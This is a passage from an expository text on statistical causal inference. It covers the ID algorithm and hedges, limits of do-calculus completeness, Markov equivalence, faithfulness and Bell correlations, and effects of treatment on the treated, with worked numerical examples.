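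*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* derives part of the principle about descendants from a weaker assumption. Suppose we know only that the mix of genotypes and natural smoking habits (whether people would smoke if left alone) is the same whether we make everyone smoke or stop everyone from smoking. We still have to show that the share of carriers is the same when nobody intervenes. Making natural smokers smoke changes nothing, so the proportion of people who are both natural smokers and carriers is the same under the first intervention as when nobody intervenes. Stopping natural non-smokers from smoking also changes nothing, so the proportion who are natural non-smokers and carriers is the same under the second intervention as when nobody intervenes. By assumption, each proportion is the same under both interventions, so neither intervention changes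 their sum, which is the share of carriers.

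## Which effects can be computed, and where the rules fall short

An investigator who applies the rules and cannot eliminate every do may have missed a step, or there may be no formula for the effect. The earlier example with a hidden coin U proved that no formula exists for the graph with X → Y and X ↔ Y, because two models fit the same data but give different effects. X and Y were strongly associated in that example, but the same problem can arise when they are independent in the data.

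Again let U be a fair coin, and let N be an independent error that equals 1 with probability 0.1. Both models have X = U. They differ in the equation for Y:

$$\text{Model 1: } Y = X \text{ xor } U \text{ xor } N \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } Y = N$$

Here "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To illustrate the models, suppose X is which of two drugs a patient takes, U is the patient's type, and Y = 1 means the patient stays ill. Doctors recognise the type and always prescribe the matching drug. In model 1, a patient stays ill with probability 0.1 on the matching drug and 0.9 on the other. In model 2, both drugs work equally well for every patient.

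The records look the same in both models. Half the patients take each drug, and 10% stay ill whichever drug they took. Suppose somebody gives drug 1 to everyone. In model 1, half the patients get the wrong drug, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. In model 2, this probability is still 0.1. All four combinations of drug and outcome occur in the data, so a failure of positivity does not explain the difference.

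A trial comparing the two drugs would find no difference in either model. In model 1, this is because each drug is wrong for half the patients. The models differ in how many people would stay ill if doctors stopped choosing between the drugs.

### Confounded components

Hidden common causes make an effect hard to identify, so it helps to group the observed variables by them. Two variables belong to the same **confounded component**, or c-component, if a path made only of bidirected edges connects them. In the smoking graph with the genotype unrecorded, the edge X ↔ Y puts smoking and cancer in one component, and tar forms a component by itself.

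Jin Tian and Pearl showed in 2002 that the joint distribution splits into one factor for each component, much as it splits into one factor for each variable when nothing is hidden. The factor for a set S, written Q[S], is the distribution of S when somebody sets all the other observed variables. For the smoking graph,

$$P(x, m, y) = Q[M]\; Q[X,Y], \qquad Q[M] = P(m \mid x), \qquad Q[X,Y] = P(x)\,P(y \mid x, m)$$

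We can find these factors by listing the variables with causes before effects, writing out the chain rule, and collecting the terms that belong to each component. Q[X,Y] is the joint distribution of smoking and cancer when an intervention fixes everyone's tar. For example, if everyone had tar, 0.5 × 0.72 = 36% of people would be smokers with cancer.

Observational data therefore always identify the effect of setting every variable outside a component. Most practical questions concern only part of a component, and the difficulty is separating that part from the rest.

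### The ID algorithm

The ID algorithm does this whenever it is possible. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl published it in 2006 as a simplification of an earlier algorithm by Tian. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, set out its seven lines, which amount to the following procedure:

1. Keep the outcome and every variable that affects it by a route avoiding the treatment. Call this set D.
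2. Divide D into confounded components, using only the bidirected edges inside D. The effect is the product of their factors, summed over every member of D except the outcome.
3. To find the factor for one of these components, C, start from the component of the whole graph that contains C and try to shrink it. Sum out any variable that is not an ancestor of C by arrows inside the current set. If the remaining variables fall into several components, keep only the one that contains C.
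4. Repeat step 3 until only C is left. If the set is still larger than C and nothing more can go, the effect is not identifiable.

For the effect of smoking on cancer, D contains tar and cancer. No bidirected edge joins them, so P(y | do(x)) is the sum over m of Q[M] Q[Y]. Tar is a component of the whole graph, and its factor is P(m | x). Cancer belongs to the component {X, Y}, so the algorithm has to remove smoking. Inside that set smoking is not an ancestor of cancer, because its only route runs through tar. Summing over smoking gives

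$$Q[Y] = \sum_{x'} P(x')\, P(y \mid x', m)$$

and multiplying by P(m | x) and summing over m gives the front-door formula. Pearl's derivation needed the idea of adding an intervention on tar. The algorithm needs no such inspiration, and it is fast. For an identifiable effect in a graph with 20 variables, the bound that Lodato and colleagues derive allows at most 402 calls of the procedure.

### Hedges

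When the algorithm gets stuck, it holds two nested sets of variables, the component C that it wanted and a larger set that it could not shrink. A pair like this is called a **hedge**. It has four properties:

- Within each set, bidirected edges connect all the members.
- The larger set contains a treatment, and the smaller one doesn't.
- Every member of the larger set has a route to the smaller one, along arrows inside the larger set.
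- Every member of the smaller set either is an outcome or affects one by a route that avoids the treatments.

The smallest hedge is in the two-drug graph, where the sets are {X, Y} and {Y}. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) prove that effects are not identifiable in the same way as for that graph, by finding two models that give the same distribution for the data but different values for the effect.

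Hedges also explain the two failures of the front-door formula described earlier. If smoking affects cancer directly as well as through tar, {X, Y} and {Y} again form a hedge. If a hazardous workplace causes both tar and cancer, the graph gains the edge M ↔ Y, and {X, M, Y} and {M, Y} form a hedge. The front-door formula gave 0.33 instead of 0.24 in that case, and no other formula using only smoking, tar and cancer could be correct in every model with that graph.

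The investigator's remaining option, short of an experiment or a stronger assumption, is to measure something else. Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should We Measure Next?*, work out which single measurements would help. They consider recording either the common causes behind one bidirected edge or the mediators along one arrow, provided that the new variable captures the whole connection and has no hidden causes in common with the others. For the graph with the hazardous workplace, their conditions give three options:

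- Record the genotype, and adjust for it.
- Record the workplace, and apply the front-door formula within each type of workplace.
- Record a mediator between smoking and tar, such as the amount of smoke inhaled, and use that as the front-door variable.

Measuring a mediator between tar and cancer would not help, because it leaves the hedge intact. The investigator would need at least two measurements if smoking affected cancer by two separate routes and a different hidden cause linked smoking to the first variable on each route. In experiments by Väänänen and colleagues, simple graphical checks settled between 87.7% and 100% of the non-identifiable cases, depending on the experiment. A slower algorithm handles the rest.

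To show that an effect is not identifiable, a hedge must be a hedge for that exact intervention. The 2006 paper on the ID algorithm also contained a corollary implying that if the effect of one treatment alone is not identifiable, neither is the joint effect of that treatment and another. Shpitser (2023) shows in *When does the ID algorithm fail?* that this is wrong and credits Ema Perković with the counterexample.

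One can picture a graph of this kind as follows. Doctors prescribe a drug, A₁, on the basis of a patient's symptoms, W. The drug and exercise, A₂, both affect recovery, Y. One hidden cause links symptoms with exercise, and another links symptoms with recovery:

$$W \rightarrow A_1 \rightarrow Y, \qquad A_2 \rightarrow Y, \qquad W \leftrightarrow A_2, \qquad W \leftrightarrow Y$$

Adjustment cannot recover the effect of exercise when doctors go on prescribing as usual. The back-door path A₂ ↔ W → A₁ → Y is open. Conditioning on symptoms (W) or the drug (A₁) would block it, but would also open A₂ ↔ W ↔ Y, because symptoms are a collider on that path and the drug is their descendant. The hedge formed by {W, A₂, Y} and {W, Y} rules out every other method.

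If somebody sets both the drug and exercise, symptoms no longer influence who gets the drug. D contains only recovery, and the algorithm starts from {W, A₂, Y}. Inside this set symptoms are not an ancestor of recovery, so it sums them out. Nothing then confounds exercise and recovery, and the set splits in two, which in the formula becomes a division:

$$P(y \mid do(a_1, a_2)) = \frac{\sum_w P(y, a_2 \mid a_1, w)\, P(w)}{\sum_w P(a_2 \mid a_1, w)\, P(w)}$$

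The numerator is the probability of exercise level a₂ and outcome y together when somebody sets the drug, and the denominator is the probability of a₂ alone. So the joint effect is identifiable even though the effect of exercise by itself is not. With the corollary corrected, an effect is identifiable exactly when the graph contains no hedge for it.

### What the completeness theorems cover

Pearl conjectured that his three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. Shpitser and Pearl proved this in 2006 in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, and Huang and Valtorta proved it independently the same year. Huang and Valtorta's proof uses an algorithm much like ID that finds a formula for every identifiable effect. The algorithm uses only two operations, summing out variables that are not ancestors and splitting a set into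 components. They derive both operations from rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability, so the rules are enough to derive any formula the algorithm finds.

The theorems apply under these conditions:

- The graph is acyclic, and the functions behind it can take any form.
- The question is the effect P(y | do(x)) of any set of observed variables on any other.
- The data are the joint distribution of all the observed variables together, and positivity holds.

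Shpitser and Pearl's version assumes that each hidden variable affects at most two observed ones. Huang and Valtorta's allows a hidden variable to affect any number of them, though one can convert graphs with such variables to the simpler kind without changing which causal effects are identifiable.

Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), z), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006). Their method first uses rule 2 to turn observations in z into actions wherever the graph permits. It then finds the joint effect on y and the remaining observations, and divides by the probability of those observations.

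An effect is "not identifiable" when the graph and the data are not enough to determine it. An investigator may still be able to draw conclusions about it by also assuming something about the functions that relate the variables, such as linearity. Instrumental variables often yield an answer this way.

### Experiments, biased samples and other populations

Investigators often have more than one observational data set. *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) reviews methods that apply the same rules to other kinds of data.

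One extension uses experiments on a variable other than the treatment. Suppose we want the effect of cholesterol, X, on heart disease, Y. Nobody can set people's cholesterol directly, but a trial can assign their diet, Z, which affects heart disease only through cholesterol. Hidden causes link diet with cholesterol and diet with heart disease. Observational data are not enough here, because {Z, X, Y} and {Y} form a hedge. The trial removes every arrow into diet, including both bidirected edges, and nothing then confounds cholesterol and heart disease. So

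$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), do(z)) = P(y \mid do(z), x)$$

by rule 3 and then rule 2. The answer is the rate of heart disease among people in the trial who were assigned diet z and had cholesterol x.

Another problem is that a sample may not represent the population. Wages, for instance, are observable only for people who have jobs. Whether such a sample can still answer the question depends on how people were selected. If a survey deliberately includes extra smokers, it still gives the right proportion of smokers who have tar and the right cancer rate for each combination of smoking and tar. But it overstates the proportion of people who smoke. The front-door formula also needs that proportion, so the investigator has to get it from another source, such as a census.

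The third extension, called transport, carries a result from one population to another. Suppose an experiment on smoking is run in the town from the running example, where half the people carry the genotype, and each participant's genotype is recorded. A second town is identical except that only 20% of people carry the genotype. To represent this difference, we add a variable for the town to the graph, with an arrow into the genotype. Conditioning on the genotype separates the town from cancer, so rule 1 lets us reuse the experiment's cancer rates for people made to smoke, which are 0.77 for carriers and 0.37 for non-carriers. In the second town, making everybody smoke would lead to a cancer rate of 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.45, compared with 0.57 in the first.

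If the towns also differed in air pollution that causes cancer, the town variable would have an arrow into cancer. Rule 1 would no longer apply, and the experimental rates could be wrong for the second town.

Several of these extensions have their own completeness theorems. For example, the rules are complete for any collection of experiments in which each data set records every variable that the experimenter did not set. Hünermund and Bareinboim make a broader claim in their summary of the field. Their diagram of the method presents the do-calculus as certain to find an estimable answer, if one exists, given a question, a graph and whatever data sets are available. They limit this claim in the text to the classes of problems that the theorems cover, and that limit has turned out to matter.

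### Data sets that record different variables

In November 2026, Kivva and colleagues proved that the rules are not complete when each data set may record any selection of the variables. Their counterexample is a small graph with a hidden variable U in the middle:

$$W \leftarrow X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z \rightarrow T$$

Three data sets are available. One records X and Z, another X and T, and the third Z and W. The goal is to find the joint distribution of W and T, although no data set records both.

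For a numerical case, let each observed variable be 1 or −1. Kivva and colleagues use a family of models in which a measures how strongly W depends on X, b how strongly T depends on Z, and c how strongly X and Z are associated:

$$P(w \mid x) = \frac{1 + a\,xw}{2}, \qquad P(t \mid z) = \frac{1 + b\,zt}{2}, \qquad P(x, z) = \frac{1 + c\,xz}{4}$$

With a = b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the three data sets contain these probabilities:

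| Pair recorded | Each combination of equal values | Each combination of opposite values |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| X and T | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Z and W | 0.275 | 0.225 |

An investigator sees only this table and the graph. Let p be the unknown probability that W = 1 when X = 1, and q the probability that W = 1 when X = −1. Since X blocks the path between Z and W, the same p and q apply whatever the value of Z. This gives one equation for Z = 1 and W = 1, and another for Z = −1 and W = 1:

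$$0.3p + 0.2q = 0.275, \qquad 0.2p + 0.3q = 0.225$$

The solution is p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. X also blocks the path between W and T, so

$$P(W{=}1, T{=}1) = 0.275p + 0.225q = 0.2625$$

This calculation works as long as the equations have a single solution. If X and Z are independent, c is 0, every entry in the table is 0.25, and both equations reduce to p + q = 1. The data then fit p = 0.75 just as well as p = 0.5, but the answer is now 0.25p + 0.25q, which is 0.25 whenever p + q = 1.

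The same thing happens for variables with any number of values. Fix w and t, and write $p_i$ for the probability of w given the i-th value of X, and $r_j$ for the probability of t given the j-th value of Z. Then

$$P(w,t) = \sum_i p_i\, P(x_i, t) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, P(x_i, z_j)\, r_j = \sum_j r_j\, P(z_j, w)$$

The last expression doesn't contain $p_i$, so every solution of the equations for $p_i$ gives the same answer. P(w, t) is therefore identifiable in every case, even though P(w | x), P(t | z) and the joint distribution of all four variables are not.

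In the family of models above, the answer is P(W = 1, T = 1) = (1 + abc)/4. We can compute c, ac and bc from the data (0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the example), but not always a and b. When c is not zero, abc equals (ac)(bc)/c, which is 0.05 in the example. When c is zero, this fraction is 0/0, even though abc is 0.

Perhaps some other formula avoids the division by zero. Kivva and colleagues prove that none does, at least among rational functions, which are fractions with a polynomial on top and another below. Write r for ac and s for bc, and suppose that abc = A/B, where A and B are polynomials in c, r and s, and B is never zero in any of these models. Then

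$$rs \cdot B(c, r, s) = c \cdot A(c, r, s)$$

for every c between 0 and 0.25 and all r and s smaller in size than c. Two polynomials that agree throughout such a region agree everywhere, so we may put c = 0. The right-hand side vanishes, which leaves rs · B(0, r, s) = 0 for all r and s. Therefore B(0, r, s) is zero wherever r and s are not, and by continuity it is zero at r = s = 0 as well. But c = r = s = 0 describes a legitimate model, the one in which X and Z are independent, and B was not supposed to be zero there.

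This rules out any derivation by the do-calculus. For variables with finitely many values, the three rules and the permitted steps of probability use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the only divisors are probabilities that positivity keeps above zero. A derivation would therefore produce a single rational formula that works in every positive model with this graph, and no such formula exists.

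The example involves no intervention, since all three data sets and the answer describe the undisturbed population. The graph only supplies conditional independences. The theorem limits what a fixed list of rules can derive, but the graph and the data still determine the answer, and a short computer program could find it by solving the equations. If each variable has only two values, two formulas are enough: P(w) times P(t) if X and Z are independent, and otherwise the formula obtained by solving for p and q.

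The result also holds when there is an intervention. The same arithmetic would apply if three trials of the same drug had each recorded one of the pairs and we wanted to know how the drug affects W and T jointly.

The theorems of 2006 still hold. Earlier proofs of completeness relied on particular algorithms and gave no general definition of it. Kivva and colleagues define the rules as complete for a given type of problem if they can derive every identifiable quantity in it. They confirm that the earlier results for observational data, for experiments that record all the remaining variables, and for conditional effects satisfy this definition.

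A complete algorithm also exists for some data sets that omit variables. *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions as Inputs* (2020) gives one for data sets with an "ancestrality" property, which means roughly that a data set recording a variable also records its observed ancestors. Two of the three data sets in the counterexample lack this property, since one contains T without Z and the other contains W without X. When a collection includes data sets that lack it, failing to find a derivation does not prove that the effect cannot be computed, and nobody has yet found an algorithm that decides the question in general.

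## Where the graph comes from and how far data can test it

The methods described so far all start from a graph that somebody has already drawn. Data can rule out some graphs, but they rarely leave only one, and the graphs that remain can imply different effects for the same intervention.

### Markov equivalence

The chain X → M → Y, the reversed chain X ← M ← Y and the fork X ← M → Y all imply only that X and Y are independent given M. Dawid therefore warned against reading such arrows as causes without a further assumption. Suppose the three variables are jointly normal with variance 1, and the correlation is 0.8 between X and M and 0.5 between M and Y. In each graph, X and Y then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the joint distribution is the same. But raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.4 on average if the first chain is right, and does nothing to Y if either of the other graphs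 is right. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses the same three graphs to show that the data can leave both the direction of the arrows and the size of the effect undetermined.

Two DAGs are **Markov equivalent** if they imply the same conditional independences. Thomas Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that this happens exactly when the graphs join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among those whose two causes are not joined to each other. X → M ← Y is not equivalent to the three graphs above, because it makes X and Y independent until one conditions on M. The graphs for the two stories about the drug are equivalent, since both join every pair of variables.

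The smoking graph has two Markov equivalent alternatives, even if the investigator has recorded the genotype. All three graphs contain M → Y ← U, because tar and genotype are not joined and their collision at cancer shows up in the data. They differ in the other two arrows:

| Arrows among genotype (U), smoking (X) and tar (M) | Effect of smoking on cancer |
|---|---|
| U → X → M | 0.24 |
| U ← X → M | 0.48 |
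| U ← X ← M | 0.24 |

In the second graph, smoking causes both the genotype and the tar, so the whole observed difference of 0.48 is an effect of smoking. In the third, tar makes people smoke and smoking changes their genotype. The effect of smoking in this graph matches that in the first only because of the numbers in this example. We know from biology, not from the data, that smoking does not change the genotype a person inherited. This is enough to rule out the last two graphs and identify the right one.

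### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The need for outside knowledge is general. Bareinboim and colleagues call their version of this result the **Causal Hierarchy Theorem**. In their terms, interventional knowledge "collapses" to observational knowledge in a given model if every model with the same observational distribution also agrees with it about all interventions. Counterfactual knowledge collapses to interventional knowledge if every model that agrees with it about all interventions also agrees about all counterfactuals. The theorem states that the models in which either collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them.

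The "almost" is needed only for counterfactuals, because observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. If the variables are dependent, the same data could come from a second model in which a single hidden cause sets all of them and none affects another. If they are independent, the data could come from a model with effects that cancel out, as in the example of the two drugs. Counterfactuals do have exceptions. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always copies X, even when somebody sets X, then experiments can determine everything about what would have happened to each unit.

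Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version that bears more directly on what a statistician could learn. They show that the exceptions also form a "meager" set, meaning one that is topologically negligible, so no amount of data could verify that a collapse has occurred. Data therefore cannot verify any assumption strong enough to justify the missing inferences in general. The result holds even when the investigator knows the time order of all the variables.

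Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. The theorem concerns inference from data alone, and the back-door and front-door formulas use data together with a graph. But the theorem does mean that observational data can refute a graph but cannot confirm it in the way they can confirm a correlation.

### What data can refute

If genotype is recorded, the smoking graph has two testable implications. Tar is independent of genotype among people with the same smoking status, and cancer is independent of smoking among people with the same tar and genotype. If smokers with the genotype had tar more often than other smokers, the graph would be wrong.

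If the genotype is unrecorded, the front-door graph can fit any distribution of smoking, tar and cancer exactly. We can let the hidden cause determine both whether a person smokes and how that person would respond to tar, and choose the responses to match the cancer rates in the data. The data therefore cannot test the graph, and a good fit is no evidence for the front-door conditions.

Recording one more variable can change this. Suppose the investigator also knows who lives under the cigarette tax. The graph is now Z → X → M → Y with X ↔ Y, where Z is the tax. It implies that tax and tar are independent given smoking. It also implies a constraint that is not a conditional independence in the data:

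$$\sum_x P(x \mid z)\, P(y \mid z, x, m) \ \text{ does not depend on } z$$

For people with tar, the numbers are:

| | Share who smoke | Cancer rate, smokers with tar | Cancer rate, non-smokers with tar | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tax | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Without the tax | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is the cancer rate that would result if everybody had tar in their lungs. The tax affects cancer only through smoking and then tar, so it can make no difference once an intervention fixes tar. Robins described this type of constraint, now called a Verma constraint, in 1986. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) introduces it with the same graph.

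This **Verma constraint** can expose a mistake that was undetectable before. If smoking also directly adds 0.1 to the probability of cancer, the weighted averages become 0.64 with the tax and 0.66 without it. The front-door formula is then wrong, and a large enough sample would show that the graph is wrong. It would not show which assumption failed, because a direct effect of the tax on cancer would also break the constraint.

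A graph with hidden causes can also imply inequalities that the data must satisfy. Suppose nobody has recorded tar, so that the tax serves as an instrument for smoking, and that 60% of people under the tax smoke and get cancer, while 60% of people without the tax smoke and stay healthy. If the graph is right, the first figure means that at least 60% of the population would get cancer if they smoked, and the second means that at least 60% would not. Both cannot be true, so the tax must affect cancer by some other route or be related to people's susceptibility. Real data are seldom this extreme, so the test is weak. According to Evans, no such test exists when the treatment is continuous, because the graph then permits every distribution.

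For discrete variables, conditional independences and Verma constraints account for all the equality constraints that a graph with hidden causes imposes on the data. There is no comparable general description of the inequalities it imposes.

Experiments can test much more than observational data can. Setting M changes only Y in the chain X → M → Y, only X in the reversed chain, and both in the fork, so one experiment distinguishes the three equivalent graphs. Yang and Bareinboim list the assumptions a graph encodes about observations, experiments and counterfactuals. Each further kind of assumption permits more inferences but is harder to falsify. Some counterfactual assumptions concern the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1), which no experiment can sample.

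### What bidirected edges leave out

The usual way of drawing hidden causes, with bidirected edges, loses some testable information. If three observed variables share one hidden cause, the graph has a bidirected edge between each pair. The graph is the same if three separate hidden causes each affect one pair, but the two cases allow different data. A single hidden coin flip can make all three variables 1 half the time and all three 0 the other half. Three independent pairwise causes cannot do this, because none of them affects all three variables.

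Evans proves, by counting graphs, that adding more kinds of edge would not solve the problem. A hidden cause can affect any group of variables, so the number of distinct patterns for n variables is at least 2^N, where N is the number of groups of size n/2. A graph whose edges each join two variables has only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 20 variables there are 184,756 groups of ten but only 190 pairs, so ordinary graphs would need more than 900 kinds of edge. Evans instead lets a single edge join any number of variables.

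Ordinary bidirected edges are still enough to decide which effects are identifiable, but not to find every way the data could contradict a graph. Even Evans's richer graphs often can't be told apart without experiments. For three variables, he counts 48 graphs, ignoring the variables' names, and they produce only eight different sets of possible distributions.

*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to samples that leave some units out. Its system assigns two graphs the same diagram exactly when no experiment on the observed variables could distinguish them.

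### When independences mislead

Software that searches for a graph usually runs the reasoning backwards. The PC algorithm, a standard method, tests for conditional independences, joins the pairs that no set of variables separates, and then looks for colliders. This requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph. (Deterministic relations can also break it.)

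Suppose that, in a linear model, each unit of a drug lowers blood pressure by 0.8 units and each unit of blood pressure raises the severity of a disease by 0.5. The drug then reduces severity by 0.4 through blood pressure. If it also has a toxic effect that raises severity by 0.4, the two effects cancel and the drug is uncorrelated with severity. The PC algorithm would find that the drug and the disease are independent but that each is related to blood pressure. It would therefore return a graph in which blood pressure is a collider, so that the disease affects blood pressure and the drug has no effect on the disease.

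The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, because for any given graph the linear coefficients that produce it have measure zero. But a sample is not enough to distinguish a correlation of exactly zero from a tiny one. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) therefore considers a stronger assumption, that every correlation the graph does not force to be zero has a magnitude above some threshold λ. Without some such assumption, a method may eventually find the right answer in every model as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all models.

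Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often the stronger assumption fails. They generated thousands of random linear models with coefficients drawn evenly from −1 to 1. For sparse graphs with ten variables, each joined to two others on average, at least one relevant correlation or partial correlation fell below the threshold in

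- nearly all models when λ was 0.1,
- about 90% when λ was 0.01, and
- about 70% when λ was 0.001.

It takes roughly 40,000 observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero at the usual 5% level, so these near-failures matter in samples of ordinary size. The problem was worse in denser graphs. Keeping all the coefficients well away from zero helped a great deal in trees, where only one path joins any two variables, but hardly at all in graphs with many paths whose effects could nearly cancel.

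These figures depend on drawing the coefficients evenly, and real coefficients may not be distributed that way. A model also counts as a failure if any of a large number of correlations is small, although Uhler and colleagues found only slightly lower failure rates when they counted just the correlations that matter for deciding which variables to join. An investigator who already knows the causal order avoids most of the trouble. In Uhler and colleagues' three-variable example, that investigator only has to test whether each coefficient is zero.

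Conditional independence is itself hard to test. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. They prove that if a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

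Conditional independence given Z is hard to test when Z is continuous, because practically no two observations share the same value of Z. X and Y could both depend on Z in a very irregular way that no finite sample reveals, and this would look just like a direct relation between them. If Z takes only a few values, one can avoid this problem by testing within each value. Independence without conditioning is also testable.

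In practice researchers have to assume that the relationships with Z are reasonably regular. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z by regression, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. Their test is reliable if both regressions are accurate enough. This requirement is mild, but it is another assumption that comes from knowledge of the subject, and researchers have to make it before they draw any arrows.

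### Bell correlations

In quantum physics, a failure of faithfulness would have to be more than an accident of the numbers. Physicists prepare two particles together and send them to distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses one of two measurements at random, A in one and B in the other, and records an outcome, S or T. All four variables are 0 or 1. The natural graph is

$$A \rightarrow S \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow T \leftarrow B$$

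where Λ is whatever the particles carry from their common source.

A round counts as a success if the outcomes agree, except that when A and B are both 1 the outcomes must differ. Whatever Λ is, it can be taken to fix in advance how each particle would respond to each measurement, because any local randomness can be included in it. No set of responses succeeds for all four combinations of measurements, so the success rate is at most 75%. This limit is a form of Bell's inequality. Quantum theory predicts success rates up to about 85%, and experiments have found rates above 75%, so the graph is wrong.

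Adding an arrow from A to T, which represents a faster-than-light influence, can reproduce the results. Let Λ be a fair coin and S = Λ. Let T equal Λ, except that it is reversed when A and B are both 1. A random error then reverses T in 15% of rounds, so the success rate is 85%. T is 1 in half of all rounds whatever A is, as in real experiments, but only because the coin is exactly fair. If Λ were 1 in 60% of rounds, then with B = 1, T would be 1 in 57% of rounds when A is 0 and 43% when A is 1. The first laboratory could then send messages faster than light by choosing A.

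Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, show that every classical causal model of such data needs fine-tuning of this kind. This holds whether the model uses faster-than-light influences, hidden causes that affect the choice of measurement, or causes that act backwards in time without forming a loop. Anyone who insists on faithfulness must therefore give up classical causal graphs for these experiments. The result also shows that methods that look only at conditional independences cannot distinguish data that violate Bell's inequality from data that satisfy it, because both show the same independences.

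### Computing effects without knowing the whole graph

An investigator who knows only the equivalence class can still identify an effect if every graph in the class gives the same answer. In the smoking example with the genotype recorded, the class identifies the joint effect of tar and genotype on cancer, but not the effect of smoking. All three graphs contain M → Y ← U and no other arrow into cancer, so P(y | do(m), do(u)) equals P(y | m, u) in each.

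The number of graphs in the class can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. Researchers instead use one diagram to represent the whole class. When there may be hidden causes and selective sampling, this is usually a **partial ancestral graph**, which marks each end of an edge as an arrowhead, a tail or undetermined. Jiji Zhang developed a version of the do-calculus for these diagrams, Perković and others found adjustment criteria, and Amin Jaber and colleagues found a complete identification algorithm. They all assumed that the sample was not selective.

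*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, March 2026) removed that assumption. Given a partial ancestral graph, its algorithm either returns a formula that is correct for every causal graph the diagram represents, or reports failure because the effect is not identifiable in at least one of them. The formula describes outcomes among the units that would be in the sample after the intervention, which may differ from outcomes in the whole population. These guarantees also assume that the diagram is correct, so the formula can be wrong if a near-cancellation misled the search that produced the diagram.

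Narrowing the class requires more knowledge or more assumptions. Ni reviews methods that assume a particular form for the equations or the errors. *Epidemiological Causal Graph Identification* (Mishra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for data that mix ordered categories with counts or measurements.

### How researchers use graphs

In applied work, researchers mostly draw the graph from what they know of the subject. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health research* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 234 articles published between 1999 and 2017 that reported using DAGs. Only 62% made at least one graph available. About half reported which adjustment variables the graph implied, and 21% stated exactly which effect the study aimed to estimate. When an article omits these details, readers often cannot check the reasoning that the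 graph was supposed to make explicit.

The published graphs had 12 variables and 29 arrows on average. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so a typical graph had no arrow between more than half of them, and investigators need to justify each omission. Only 37% of the graphs included any unobserved variable. Taken literally, the rest imply that the investigators had measured every common cause, which is implausible for most health data.

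In *The tale wagged by the DAG* (2016), the epidemiologists Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith object to the standing that graphs and potential outcomes have gained in their field. They accept that DAGs can be useful but argue that the approach can narrow what researchers will count as a cause, and that a tidy graph built on poor biological or social assumptions leads to wrong and possibly harmful conclusions. They prefer "inference to the best explanation", in which scientists compare rival accounts against many kinds of evidence.

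Several replies appeared with the article. Blakely, Lynch and Bentley (2016) state their position in their title, *DAGs and the restricted potential outcomes approach are tools, not theories of causation*. In *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016) argue that the critics misrepresented the formal methods, whose purpose is to make assumptions explicit.

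Krieger and Davey Smith are right that a graph is no better than the knowledge behind it, and the results on equivalence and faithfulness show how little of that knowledge a single data set can supply. But comparing explanations still requires assumptions. Someone who doubts that smoking causes cancer only through tar could look at animal experiments, the chemistry of smoke, or whether a cigarette tax changes cancer rates as the Verma constraint requires. The graph is useful here because it identifies the tar assumption as the claim to investigate.

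## Individual counterfactuals and the shape of mechanisms

Even a correct graph leaves some causal questions open. Some concern what would have happened to people who took one action if they had taken another, and do-notation often cannot express these. Others can be answered only if the investigator knows something about the functions behind the arrows, such as that a treatment never harms anyone.

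### Questions that do-notation cannot express

In the smoking example, 69% of smokers get cancer. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) doesn't tell us how many smokers would have got cancer if they had not smoked, because it describes the whole population, and smokers carry the genotype more often than other people. Writing P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), X = 1) doesn't help either, because do-notation conditions on values that hold after the intervention, and after do(X = 0) there are no smokers.

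In potential-outcomes notation, the quantity is P(Y(0) = 1 | X = 1). Smokers would have the same genotypes if they had not smoked, and 80% of them are carriers. Without smoking, carriers get cancer with probability 0.53 and non-carriers with probability 0.13, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.45. The **effect of treatment on the treated** is the smokers' actual probability of cancer minus this value, or 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.24.

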